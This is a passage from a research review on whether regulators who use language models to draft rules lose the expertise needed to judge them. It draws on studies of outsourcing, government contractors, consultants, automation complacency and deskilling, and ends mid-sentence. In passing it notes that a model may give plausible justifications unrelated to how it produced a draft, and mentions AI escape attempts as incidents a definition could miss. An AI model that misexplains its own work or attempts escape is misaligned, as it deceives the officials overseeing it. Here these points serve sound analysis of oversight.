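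Weigelt and Sarkar (2012), in *Performance implications of outsourcing for technological innovations*, describe a trade-off: outsourcing during the early stages of a new technology makes a company more efficient but less adaptable. The trade-off was less severe for companies that were good at solving complex problems. If the same holds for drafting, an agency whose staff have written rules for years could use AI with relatively little risk, at least until those people retire. A new AI regulator would have less experience to draw on. However, Weigelt measured market performance, which depends on many things besides a bank's ability to judge what it buys.

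*Onshore and offshore outsourcing of technology development and firm performance* reports that companies that outsourced technology development abroad did better financially, while outsourcing at home did not necessarily help. This doesn't refute the findings about knowledge, because a company can make more money while its engineers know less. But it does show that the loss can be worth accepting, and a regulator might reasonably decide the same about some of its routine paperwork.

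A defender of outsourcing could also argue that a buyer doesn't need expertise if it writes a good enough contract. *What Firms Make vs. What They Know* (Kapoor and Adner, 2012) has evidence on this from the memory-chip industry, where 36 companies competed through twelve generations of chips between 1974 and 2005. Making a chip requires a mask (a kind of stencil that carries the circuit design) and a resist (a light-sensitive coating). Some companies made their own masks and others bought them, but all bought the resist. Kapoor and Adner measured what each company knew about masks and resists by counting its recent patent applications on them.

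Companies that bought their masks were slower to bring out new chips than companies that made their own. In the 2009 working version of the study, the estimated lag was 2.5 quarters when the new generation only improved existing components, and five quarters when it also changed how the components worked together. Knowledge of masks and resists made up for much of this lag, but not all of it. For buyers whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average, the lags were one quarter and 2.7 quarters.

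The people Kapoor and Adner interviewed did not think contracts could replace expertise. A manager at a company that bought its components said expertise allowed it to write contracts and monitor suppliers. Purchasing staff worked with engineers to draw up the specifications. Kapoor and Adner also retell Toyota's experience of buying electronics from Denso. Toyota engineers admitted their colleagues had sometimes asked "silly or naive" questions in negotiations, and said the discussions improved after Toyota invested in learning electronics. An official who writes instructions for a language model is in much the same position. A detailed prompt can prevent many mistakes, but she has to know what to put in it.

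### Doing some of the work and buying the rest

Besides studying electronics, Toyota began developing some electronic systems itself while still buying others from Denso. Many companies divide work this way, and the patent study provides a rough test of how they should do it.

A company that files patents in chemistry and electronics and wants to outsource half its applications could hand over all the electronics work, or half the work in each field. Reitzig and Wagner expected the second arrangement to preserve more knowledge, because the company would keep some practice in both fields. They compared the mix of technologies in each company's in-house and outsourced filings. Companies with identical mixes filed about 7% more oppositions than otherwise similar companies whose mixes didn't overlap at all. That gain is modest compared with the 27% loss from full outsourcing, and it didn't hold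 up in every check.

The researchers think the result suggests that companies were forgetting things they had known, as well as failing to learn new ones. They also saw no sign that the damage accelerates once outsourcing passes a certain level, so their data don't identify a share of work that is safe to outsource. For a regulator, the equivalent of splitting each field would be to have staff write some of the definitions, guidance and justifications, instead of giving a whole category to AI.

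The most knowledgeable carmaker in Takeishi's study relied on more than practice to keep its expertise. Its engineers had to work on several related parts before they could become managers, unless they chose a specialist career. They wrote reports on what they had learned for their successors, and the company ran internal classes. Department heads disliked losing experienced people to rotation, and at other carmakers they often prevented it. When Takeishi asked one of those companies how engineers learned about a newly assigned part, he was told, "They learn from suppliers." He doubted that this taught them enough to evaluate the suppliers. Some carmakers also practised "shadow engineering", in which their own engineers did part of the supplier's task, but Takeishi calls his evidence on how well this works sketchy.

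Doing part of the work doesn't necessarily improve a company's judgment of the rest. In the memory-chip study, knowing more about resist helped companies that bought everything, but made no clear difference for those that made their own masks. An industry expert suggested that companies that depend on suppliers for most of their technology have more reason to learn how to manage those suppliers.

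### How AI differs from an outside supplier

Like outsourcing, AI drafting takes away chances to learn by doing the work. An official who has AI draft a definition no longer searches through past incidents to write it, just as an in-house lawyer who outsources patent work no longer searches the prior art. The official then has to find another way to learn what she would have noticed during the search.

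She may have better ways to learn it than a company with an outside law firm. Part of the problem with outsourced patents was that the attorneys learned about rivals and the company knew its own strategy, but neither knew both. A language model can work with the agency's own files and answer questions at any hour. She could ask which definitions it rejected, or how its draft would treat each of the last fifty incidents, and keep asking long after most suppliers would not put up with it. But Toyota's engineers also had experts to ask, and their questions were poor until they had studied the subject. The model may also give a plausible justification that had little to do with how it produced the draft.

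AI is also far easier to replace. A company that regrets closing its patent department has to recruit new lawyers and wait while they learn its technology. An agency can switch to another model in a day, so it is less likely to become dependent on a single supplier. But switching doesn't improve its own staff's knowledge, and somebody still has to judge which model writes the better rule. Legal fees also limit how much drafting a company sends out, whereas an agency can have a model draft every definition, memo and letter for very little money, and may hand over far more than any company in these studies did.

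A widely used model also serves thousands of institutions at once. Takeishi found that suppliers carried know-how from one carmaker to another, which is bad for a company trying to stay ahead. Regulators mostly gain when good ideas spread, but the same omissions spread too. If thirty agencies ask one model to define a serious incident and it always offers a definition based on harm, none of them will find an alternative in the others' rules. Carmakers that shared a supplier still had engineers who knew different things, so at least some of them could notice a weakness in the supplier's designs.

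Companies also find out sooner than regulators when their judgment has slipped. A chipmaker that manages its suppliers badly can see within a few quarters that its rivals are already selling the next generation of chips. A regulator whose definition of an incident leaves out an AI's failed escape attempts receives fewer reports, and may conclude that AI is getting safer.

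## What happened when governments hired outsiders for policy work?

Governments also outsource work that they still have to judge, including drafting policy. US agencies pay contractors to help write regulations, state transport departments hire consultants to plan roads, and English hospitals buy management advice. These cases resemble AI drafting more than carmakers' use of suppliers does, but they are harder to interpret because the bodies that hire the most outsiders were often already short of skilled staff.

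### Contractors who help write federal rules

When a US agency makes a rule, it usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final version that has the force of law. Bridget Dooling and the political scientist Rachel Augustine Potter surveyed agency staff and interviewed 45 officials, contractors and experts to find out who does this work. They report in *Rulemaking by Contract* (2022) that contractors take part in almost every stage. Some download and sort comments. Others review research, estimate costs and benefits, or draft replies to critics. Potter told Federal News Network that a contractor may write the first draft of a proposed rule, including the preamble that explains it, although some agencies never use contractors in rulemaking.

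US law lets contractors help with drafting but reserves decisions about a rule's content for federal employees. In practice, the two are hard to separate. One agency employee said contractors do everything "up to pushing the big red policymaking button".

*Regulatory Body Shops* (Dooling and Potter, 2024) divides contractors into three types. Ministerial contractors do administrative work. Expertise contractors supply a particular scientific or technical input, usually once and for a short time. "Regulatory body shops" are firms whose people work on many kinds of tasks inside the agency for long periods, much like staff. According to Christopher Walker's review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Dooling and Potter see little short-term risk in paying someone to sort comments or do a single analysis. They worry about body shops, where neither the public nor people inside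 the agency can easily tell who did what.

A language model can fill any of these roles. It acts as a ministerial contractor when the official uses it to sort thousands of comments on her definition of a serious incident, and much more like a body shop when it drafts every definition, preamble and reply that leaves her office.

Agencies turn to contractors because they lack staff, need expertise they don't have or want a rule finished faster. Nobody knows how much they spend on this. In Brookings' *How much of rulemaking is done by contractors?*, Potter searched federal records from 2001 to 2021 for contracts labelled as regulatory or cost-benefit analysis. These averaged $39 million a year, which she considers a small part of the total because agencies can record similar work under vaguer headings. In 2020, the Department of Homeland Security spent 14 times as much on such contracts as the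 Transportation Department, although Homeland Security issued 12 significant rules and Transportation issued 13. The spending records don't show which department's own staff are better at finding flaws in a draft rule.

### The "doom loop"

Dooling and Potter warn that body shops could deplete an agency's rulemaking staff in the long run through a process they call a "doom loop". An agency short of rule writers brings in contractors to get through a difficult period. It keeps issuing rules on schedule, so its leaders and its overseers in Congress think it is doing well. The temporary arrangement becomes permanent, and the agency never builds the staff it would need to end it. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that commissioned the research, gives a milder warning in *Contractors in Rulemaking* (2022).

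In this account, the agency loses competence because it stops hiring and training people, even if its existing staff forget nothing. This is closer to missed learning than to deskilling. The agency's steady output then hides the loss, which fits the fifth link in the argument.

The evidence for the loop is much weaker than the evidence about what contractors do. One interviewee described a "slippery slope" on which a contractor takes on more and more work for an understaffed agency, and Potter found that leaders sometimes sign off on a rule without knowing who worked on it. But a survey and interviews can't show whether an agency's own staff became less able after the contractors arrived, so Dooling and Potter present hollowing out as a possibility. They also found no concrete evidence that contractors had improperly influenced a rule.

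### Road costs in fifty states

Road projects, unlike rules, have results that can be measured in dollars. State transport departments usually hire construction companies to build their roads. The department's engineers or consultants draw up plans and estimate the cost, companies bid for the work, and the department inspects the result and negotiates changes. A vague plan makes companies bid higher to cover their risk and leads to expensive renegotiation later.

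Liscow, Nober and Slattery (2024), in *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs*, surveyed 123 officials and 211 construction contractors about how their states manage procurement, and collected the costs of 250 similar resurfacing projects, five from each state. In the newest version of the research, Liscow, Slattery and Nober (2025), in *State Capacity and Infrastructure Costs*, report that 88% of officials and 59% of contractors were concerned about understaffing, and that 64% of officials and 78% of contractors said reliance on consultants increased costs. One contractor complained that outside inspectors asked the builders for their quantities so that the inspectors' own numbers would match. If that is accurate, the state was paying for inspections that did not independently check the builders' quantities.

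The researchers then compared the survey answers and staffing records with the cost per mile of road lane, allowing for differences in weather, wages, population density and project type.

| Difference between states | Associated difference in cost | How strong is the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| One more highway employee per 1,000 residents | 26% lower | Weak; chance alone would produce a link this strong more than one time in ten |
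| Staff rated "neither low nor high" quality instead of "moderately high" | About 29% higher | Weak; does not survive a correction for the number of questions tested |
| Respondents more inclined to say that consultants raise costs (by one standard deviation) | 19% higher | Stronger; survives the correction |

The correction matters because Liscow and colleagues tested 79 survey answers. Even if none were related to costs, about eight would look significant at the 10% level by chance. The staffing estimate is for adding one highway employee per 1,000 residents, which would more than double the workforce in the average state, where there are about 0.9 per 1,000.

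The link with consultants is the firmest of the three, but it is based on respondents' answers about how consultants affect costs, not on how much states use them. Liscow (2026), in *Why Is US Transportation Infrastructure So Expensive to Build?*, summarises the result as a link between less consultant use and lower costs, which goes further than the 2024 measure can support. Officials in an expensive state may blame consultants because they know that their roads are expensive. The projects began in 2018 or 2019 and the survey took place in 2022, so respondents had time to form that view. Consultants' own high fees, however, can't explain the link, because the cost figures cover only payments to construction companies. The researchers suspect that consultants who don't know the department well make mistakes in the plans and slow down decisions on site.

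These correlations don't show which changes would lower a state's costs. A well-run state might both hire good engineers and write clear contracts, for example, and the savings might come from the contracts. The findings are also uncertain because only about 13.5% of the officials and 3% of the contractors contacted replied, and people with a grievance may have been more willing to answer.

### Consultants in English hospitals

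Research on English hospitals has the advantage of following the same organisations over time. In *The impact of management consultants on public service efficiency*, Kirkpatrick, Sturdy and colleagues studied almost all of England's acute hospital trusts, the public bodies that run general hospitals, from 2009/10 to 2012/13. The average trust spent about £1.2 million a year on consultants' advice about its strategy, structure, management or operations. They compared this spending with an official index of what each trust's treatments cost, where 100 is the national average and 110 means unit costs are 10% higher.

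Trusts that spent more on consultants were less efficient, even allowing for size, teaching status, workload, number of sites and local prices. Each additional £100,000 spent on consultants was associated with a rise of about 0.1 points on the index and, on a second measure, with £880 in extra costs. The size of the association is less clear than its direction, because these figures are hard to reconcile. A rise of 0.1 points is 0.1% of unit costs, or roughly £325,000 for a trust with an average budget. The second measure is spending per bed, so the £880 may be the increase for each bed rather than for the whole trust.

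The researchers studied the same four years again in *The management consultancy effect* (2021) and found signs that hiring consultants leads to hiring more of them. In an article about the two studies, Sturdy and Kirkpatrick write that a trust's past use of consultants was a key predictor of its future use, although efficiency had not improved. Reforms such as outsourcing and the private financing of hospital buildings also had worse results for efficiency when consultants had advised on them. Consultants did have a small positive effect in a minority of trusts.

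The repeat hiring fits the doom loop, in which temporary help becomes permanent, but a trust with a lasting problem would also keep buying advice. The studies didn't measure how well managers could judge the advice, so they don't show that anyone's competence declined. The first hospital study offers other explanations for the inefficiency, including high prices, poor advice, disruption and managers who failed to act on good recommendations.

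### Which came first, the weakness or the outsiders?

The Management Consultancies Association, which represents British consulting firms, rejected the findings. In a reply printed with Sturdy and Kirkpatrick's article, its chief executive, Tamzen Isacsson, called the method flawed and the national statistics crude. She objected that the researchers had interviewed no clients and had not focused on improvements in the quality of care. She also argued that trusts in financial difficulty are more likely to seek outside help, so blaming the consultants would reverse cause and effect.

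This problem, known as reverse causation, affects all the research on governments and outsiders. In the US, for example, the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group with business backing, writes model bills that state legislators can copy. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that legislators relied on these bills more in states that gave them little time and few staff to develop their own policies. A researcher who simply compared legislatures might conclude that copying bills had made some of them weak, when they copied partly because they were already weak. Federal rulemaking may follow the same pattern. The Environmental Protection Agency spends far more than any other agency on the contracts that Potter counted, and Brookings notes that it has long been short of staff.

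Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested this objection in three ways. Consultancy spending still went with lower efficiency after they allowed for each trust's efficiency in the previous year. They found the same when they used the previous year's consultancy spending, which at least puts the supposed cause before the effect. They also reversed the analysis to test whether inefficient trusts hired more consultants, and found no significant relationship. Sturdy and Kirkpatrick add that the heaviest users of consultants employed relatively more managers than other trusts, which is surprising if trusts hire consultants to make up for a shortage of managers. The researchers checked one measure of quality, patients' ratings of their experience, and found no link with consultancy spending.

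These tests make the association's explanation less likely but can't rule it out. Managers often see a deficit coming, and if they hire consultants a year before it appears in the accounts, the spending comes first even though the trouble caused it. Kirkpatrick and colleagues also infer from their model's close fit to the data that it probably omits nothing important. That is weak evidence, because a trust's efficiency is usually close to the previous year's, so a model that includes the previous year's figure will fit well whatever else it leaves out.

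### Retirements in California

Researchers need an event that weakens an agency for reasons unrelated to its performance to separate cause from effect. Retirement roughly fits, since civil servants tend to leave when they qualify for a pension, whether or not their projects are going well.

Liscow and colleagues used retirements to study California's transport department, which has about 7,000 engineers in 12 districts. In simplified form, they estimated:

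average outcome = district effect + year effect + β × share of engineers retiring + γ × number of projects

The district effect works like the company effect in the patent study, and the year effect accounts for changes that affected the whole state, such as a rise in the price of asphalt. The coefficient β therefore measures what happened when a district lost more of its engineers than usual. For every additional 1% of engineers who retired, the average cost of projects awarded that year rose by 4.3%, and the average project took 11.7 days longer. The researchers estimate that the extra costs were about six times what the department saved in salaries and benefits.

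This is better evidence of cause than the comparison of 50 states, but it has weaknesses. Engineers might retire early to avoid a difficult set of projects, although the result held when the researchers allowed for the mix of project types. The increase in the median project's cost was smaller, at 2.3%, and could be due to chance. Most importantly, a retirement removes a worker as well as their knowledge, and the extra work for the remaining engineers could by itself cause mistakes. In the 2024 paper, Liscow and colleagues cite a study by Warren in which retirements increased the workload of federal purchasing officers, and their contracts became more expensive and more likely to need renegotiation.

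A separate analysis of about 1,700 Californian projects used pay above the norm for a job title as a rough measure of an engineer's quality. Projects cost 14% less per mile when the engineer in charge of the whole project was at the 75th percentile of quality instead of the 25th. The quality of the engineer who supervised construction had no clear effect on total cost by itself, although better supervisors reduced overruns. Liscow and colleagues suggest that decisions made during planning and bidding limit what a supervisor can achieve. If policy work is similar, an official who only reviews a finished draft can prevent some mistakes but has less influence than whoever decided what the draft should cover. This fits the earlier evidence that reviewers tend to work within the terms of the proposal they receive. However, the engineer in charge of the whole project stays in charge until the road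 is finished, so the result doesn't isolate the value of planning.

The retirement study shows that losing experienced staff is harmful, but it doesn't show whether outsiders cause staff to lose their skills. Finding that weak agencies hire more outsiders wouldn't refute the doom loop, because the loop begins with a weak agency hiring them. The disputed step is the next one, in which the outsiders keep the agency weak or make it weaker. The hospital studies come closest to testing that step in government, but they measure efficiency, not judgment. The study of companies' outsourced patent work is better evidence because it tracked how often the same firms challenged their rivals as their outsourcing changed.

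Limiting the use of outsiders would help an agency recover if they are eroding its skills. But if the agency hires them only because it is already weak, a limit would leave the same weak staff without help. The agency would need money to recruit and train people before it could safely stop using contractors.

### From contractors to language models

When an experienced rule writer retires, a language model can take over much of her drafting, so her colleagues don't have to work longer hours. But it can't replace what she knew about why the agency rejected a similar definition six years ago, unless somebody wrote it down. Liscow and colleagues can't say how much of the extra cost in California came from lost knowledge and how much from overwork, so their 4.3% figure is not a forecast for an agency that fills its vacancies with AI.

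AI's work on a rule could also be harder to detect than a contractor's. Potter could trace part of the contracting because agencies have to report what they buy. If an AI model comes with an office software subscription, the spending records won't show whether it wrote one paragraph of a rule or all of it. Leaders who already sign rules without knowing which contractors worked on them would know even less about AI's role.

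At some agencies, though, a contractor already writes the first draft of a rule and an official reviews it. If she starts instructing a model instead, she may do more of the thinking than before, because she has to decide what to ask for and has no experienced consultant to fill the gaps. Whether AI drafting gives an agency's officials more or less practice therefore depends partly on who was drafting before.

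Understaffed regulators have the most to gain from fast AI drafting, so they may well adopt it first. In five years, a survey might find that the agencies that use AI most have the weakest staff, but this would prove as little as the comparison of state legislatures. A more useful study would test officials' unaided skill before their agency adopts AI and again some years later.

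## How carefully do people check machine output?

An official may know how to test a definition and still approve a bad one because she read it too quickly. The outsourcing studies can't show this because they cover what companies and agencies did, not how closely anyone read. Psychologists have studied the problem directly, first with people who watch control panels and aircraft instruments, and more recently with recruiters, civil servants and office workers.

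### Bainbridge's "impossible task"

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) described industrial plants where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator to watch the computer and step in when something goes wrong. Experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. Keeping a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down a reading without taking it in. An alarm can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

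The other difficulty is that the company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. It weighs more factors and works faster, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. If the company automated the decision because human judgment wasn't good enough, the operator has little basis for judging the results. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. She concluded that a person can check a computer's decisions in detail only if the computer works by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when this is less efficient.

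An official who reviews a definition has some advantages over the plant operator. The draft doesn't change while she reads it, and she can return to it the next day or show it to a colleague. The half-hour limit on watching a display is therefore weak evidence about her attention. But if her agency uses a model because it knows more law than the staff do, she too can only judge whether the draft seems acceptable, and fluent drafts usually do. Bainbridge also noted that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to manage. A model may similarly hide the problem with a badly chosen definition by writing plausible guidance around it, whereas a person given the same task might get stuck and complain.

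### How good drafts lead to less checking

Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that automation complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. In an experiment that Parasuraman and two colleagues published in 1993, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system watched the engine gauges. The volunteers missed far more of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied during the session. They did well when monitoring the system was their only task.

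An official could become complacent in the same way. The model's first drafts are good, so she finds little to correct even when she reads them closely. She has other work that nobody else will do, and she gives it some of the time she had spent on the drafts. She then finds fewer flaws, partly because she is reading less carefully, and takes this as further evidence that the drafts are good.

Suppose one AI draft in fifty has a serious gap. The chance that thirty drafts in a row have none is 0.98^30, or about 55%, so a long clean run is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. If a careful review takes two hours and always finds the gap, an agency spends 100 hours reading for each gap it catches. If the model improves until only one draft in 500 has a gap, that rises to 1,000 hours. Careful reading becomes harder to justify as the model improves, although a gap that gets through may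 do as much harm as before. Some skimming is therefore sensible, but it becomes complacency when the reviewer checks less than the possible harm warrants.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of mistake. People may fail to act because the machine didn't alert them, or they may follow its advice when better evidence contradicts it. The official would make the first mistake if the model attached a list of open issues to its draft and she looked into only those.

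Parasuraman and Manzey found automation complacency and automation bias in both experts and novices. Simple practice did not remove complacency. Automation bias affected teams as well as individuals, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. An agency therefore can't rely on a memo telling staff to review AI drafts carefully, or on a second signature. However, most of this evidence comes from simulated cockpits and control tasks, and changes to the work itself might still help, such as having reviewers write down their own view first.

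There are signs that AI assistants have similar effects. The social psychologist Nicolas Spatola (2026) describes his own experiments in an opinion article, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*. He reports that people came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers than on systems that supported their own deliberation. When the system later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. A finished draft is a direct answer, while a list of questions about the official's own draft would be closer to support for deliberation.

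### Do civil servants defer to algorithms?

The political scientists Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested automation bias in public decisions with three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023. Participants judging teachers saw a prediction of each teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 citizens, people were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert.

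The second experiment, with 904 citizens, had the same result. It also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call following advice when it fits a stereotype "selective adherence". The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. It took place shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to look for childcare benefits fraud, and the researchers suspect the scandal had made civil servants more alert to bias.

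These results suggest that people don't trust advice just because it comes from a machine, which is reassuring for an agency choosing between a model and a consultant. But they don't show that people check either source carefully. Someone who follows an algorithm's wrong prediction, and would have followed the same prediction from an expert, makes a mistake that this design doesn't count as automation bias. The experiments also gave people little time to become complacent, which happens over a long run of good output.

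*'Just like I thought'* (2023) describes an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition, and explanations did not change their trust. The researchers concluded that officers don't follow AI blindly and could correct some of its mistakes, but that a fair system may fail to correct the officers' own biases. If policy staff are similar, an official will probably challenge a draft that conflicts with her views and approve one that matches them. If she already thinks of incidents as harms, a harm-based definition would seem natural to her, and she would be unlikely to notice what it leaves out.

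### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked whether a more accurate AI system could make the people who use it less accurate. His paper begins with a simple model of a recruiter who sees an AI signal about a job candidate and estimates the probability P that the candidate is good. Checking the candidate herself costs her C, measured as a share of what a correct decision is worth, and always gives the right answer. She checks only if

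C ≤ P ≤ 1 − C

If C is 0.1, she checks when the AI leaves her between 10% and 90% sure that the candidate is good. Otherwise she follows the AI and accepts a small risk of error. A more accurate system leaves her nearly sure more often, so she checks fewer candidates. She would check everyone and make no mistakes with a useless system, and she wouldn't need to check with a perfect one, but with anything in between she follows some bad advice. A better system can therefore lead to worse decisions, even though the recruiter is acting sensibly given the effort checking takes.

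Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and select people with strong mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey of adult skills, so he knew how well each applicant had done in mathematics. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect system, one that was right about 85% of the time, one right about 75% of the time, or no system. Recruiters knew how accurate their system was and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The main results exclude the first 12 applications, which served as practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

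Recruiters with the 75% system spent more time on each application and followed the system's advice less often than those with the 85% system. They also scored higher on a ten-point scale that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it. The difference in how often the two groups chose correctly could have been due to chance. In *Human-AI collaboration*, a critique of the study, Collins (2024) estimated each group's accuracy from the published regression results.

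| Help that recruiters received | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters, as estimated by Collins |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Stronger AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Collins draws nearly the opposite lesson from Dell'Acqua's experiment. Recruiters with the stronger system would have been right about 85% of the time if they had accepted every recommendation. They were right only 74% of the time, so they must have overruled good advice much more often than bad. Collins thinks firms should take people out of simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to keep them alert. He also points out that the instructions described the stronger system as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" with "some". Nobody can tell whether the wording or the systems' quality made recruiters work harder,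 and he doubts that a new experiment would find the same gap in accuracy.

The finding about effort is more convincing than the one about accuracy, and it agrees with the older research on complacency. But the study also shows that people who are willing to overrule a machine oversee it well only if they reject the right outputs. Recruiters who reported more experience did better than others with the weaker system and worse with the stronger and perfect ones, apparently because they relied more on their own judgment whichever system they used.

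Removing the person is also much less attractive in policy drafting. Collins can recommend it for recruitment because test scores show that the AI alone did better. No such score exists for definitions of a serious AI incident, so an agency can't learn that its model is right 85% of the time and stop checking.

### What office workers say they check

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used language models at work at least once a week, nearly all of whom used ChatGPT. They described real tasks, giving 936 usable examples, and said they had thought critically in 555 of them (59%). They were less likely to report critical thinking when they were more confident that the AI could do the task, and more likely to report it when they were more confident in their own ability.

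These are correlations between people's own reports, so they don't show that trusting AI makes anyone careless. People may instead trust it most with routine tasks that need little thought. Lee and colleagues also note that someone who uses a model's text unchanged may still have thought hard about whether to change it.

When describing how they checked output, 125 of the 319 workers mentioned testing it against fairly objective criteria, such as whether code ran or whether a text met a client's requirements, and 114 mentioned comparing the information with outside sources. Seventy-seven applied looser standards, such as whether advice was practical or relevant. Only six described critical thinking as working out their goals before they turned to the tool. These numbers count how many workers mentioned each practice, not how often they did it. Still, they suggest that workers mostly associate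 checking with the answer they received rather than with whether they asked the right question. Some workers also said that they had too little time, that checking wasn't part of their job, or that they couldn't improve an answer on an unfamiliar subject.

Röttger and colleagues observed people editing AI drafts lightly. This is firmer evidence about behaviour, but nobody in that study was looking for mistakes in a rule. No known experiment has given officials AI-drafted policies with deliberate gaps and counted how many gaps they found.

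### Why missing clauses get past reviewers

A policy draft is harder to check than an alarm or a calculation. An alarm shows the operator when to look and often where. An accountant who doubts a total can add up the figures again and get a definite answer. Some flaws in a policy draft can be checked just as definitively, including wrong dates, contradictions and references to studies that don't exist, although even invented references have passed official review.

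The worst flaws are omissions, because nothing on the page shows them. If a definition covers only harm, every sentence in it may be accurate, lawful and consistent with the rest of the text. The official will notice that it leaves out failed escapes only if she already has them in mind. Unlike checking twelve cross-references, looking for omissions has no clear end, because she can't list everything the definition might have covered.

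In 1978, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed that people can overlook what a list leaves out. They used a diagram of reasons why a car might not start, with branches for the battery, the fuel system, the ignition and so on, and a last one for "all other problems". People estimated what share of failures belonged to each branch. For some people, the researchers removed several major branches, so those causes now belonged under "all other problems". Estimates for that branch should have risen from about 8% to 47%, but they rose only to 14%. Experienced car mechanics were also largely insensitive to the omissions, even though they surely knew about the missing causes, such as ignition faults.

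The experiment involved no AI, and a human colleague's draft can mislead a reviewer in the same way. But a colleague who considered and rejected a conduct-based definition can tell the reviewer so. A model can also list alternatives, perhaps well, but usually only if someone asks. Outsiders provide another check. A disability group that reads a proposed definition will notice if it leaves out unlawful refusals of benefits, because its members have a reason to look for them. No group has an obvious reason to check whether a definition covers near misses inside AI companies, except perhaps safety researchers.

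### Laws that rely on a human reviewer

Many governments respond to worries about AI by requiring a person to review its output. Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued from the evidence that people often can't do the oversight these policies expect of them. The policies may do harm, because they make it acceptable to use a faulty or controversial system on the grounds that somebody is supervising it. They can also shift the blame for its mistakes from the leaders who chose the system to the employee who approved its output. Green would require an agency, before adopting a system, to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit its case to public review.

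Spatola has a similar worry about newer American laws. He sees real progress in the inventories, impact assessments and human review that several states have introduced, but warns that review can become "procedural theater" if officials are short of time and their managers reward speed. He recommends testing whether staff can still detect a system's failures after using it for a long time.

One reply to Green is that people sometimes resist bad advice. The Dutch police officers didn't follow recommendations blindly, and the civil servants tested after the benefits scandal showed no selective adherence. Another is that catching errors is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price point out that people can also take responsibility, give reasons or slow a process down. An official who misses a flaw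 in a draft can still answer for it in court. These replies support keeping a person involved, but they don't justify the assumption Green mainly disputes, that the person will catch errors.

Green was mostly concerned with systems that help decide individual cases, such as who gets bail or benefits. A rule usually gets more scrutiny than one of those decisions, since lawyers, senior officials and often the public read it before it takes effect. But his burden of proof would be harder to meet for drafting. An agency can compare thousands of benefit decisions with later appeals, but it writes few definitions and may never learn what they missed. It could plant gaps in drafts to see whether reviewers notice, but only sparingly. Bainbridge warned against artificially increasing a computer's failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

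## Do people lose the skills they hand to AI?

Careful reading won't help an official who can no longer tell a good definition from a bad one, or never learned how. Researchers have to test people without the machine to find out whether using it made them lose skills or kept them from learning them. They have done this with pilots, doctors, programmers and schoolchildren.

### What airline pilots remember

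Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 working Boeing 747 pilots fly a simulator with and without their usual automation. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, and all had once trained thoroughly in flying by hand and navigating by radio beacon. Only two still practised flying without any automatic guidance, and none practised navigating without the flight computer.

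The pilots had kept most of their manual flying skill. On the arrival, when they flew manually along a route the computer had worked out, they missed 10% of their assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and the average miss was 732 feet. When they also had to navigate for themselves, they missed 16%, by an average of 4,686 feet. They had more trouble with the mental parts of the job, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising a failed instrument. In one test, the researchers switched off the automatic warnings and gave the pilot a false altimeter reading, while the other altimeters stayed correct. The pilot had to notice the disagreement, much as a reviewer has to notice that a draft conflicts with something else she knows.

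A 1971 experiment found the same division. Its pilots stopped flying altogether for four months and kept their hand skills, but they got significantly worse at remembering procedures and doing mental calculations. This is discouraging for policy staff, because their work is almost entirely mental.

But the pilots in the newer study hadn't stopped working, and some had kept their thinking skills better than others. About every two minutes, the researchers asked them what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand without guidance. Those whose minds wandered more under automation did worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues suggest that people may keep these skills if they supervise the machine actively. An official might do this by deciding what a definition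 should cover before opening the model's draft. However, the study had only 16 volunteers, and the link could simply mean that better pilots concentrate more. Nobody had tested the same pilots before they relied on automation, so the study can't show how much skill each had lost.

### Polish doctors with the AI switched off

Recent claims that AI causes deskilling mostly cite a study of colonoscopies, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors kept doing some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the doctors' unaided results from the three months before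 the software arrived with those from the three months after.

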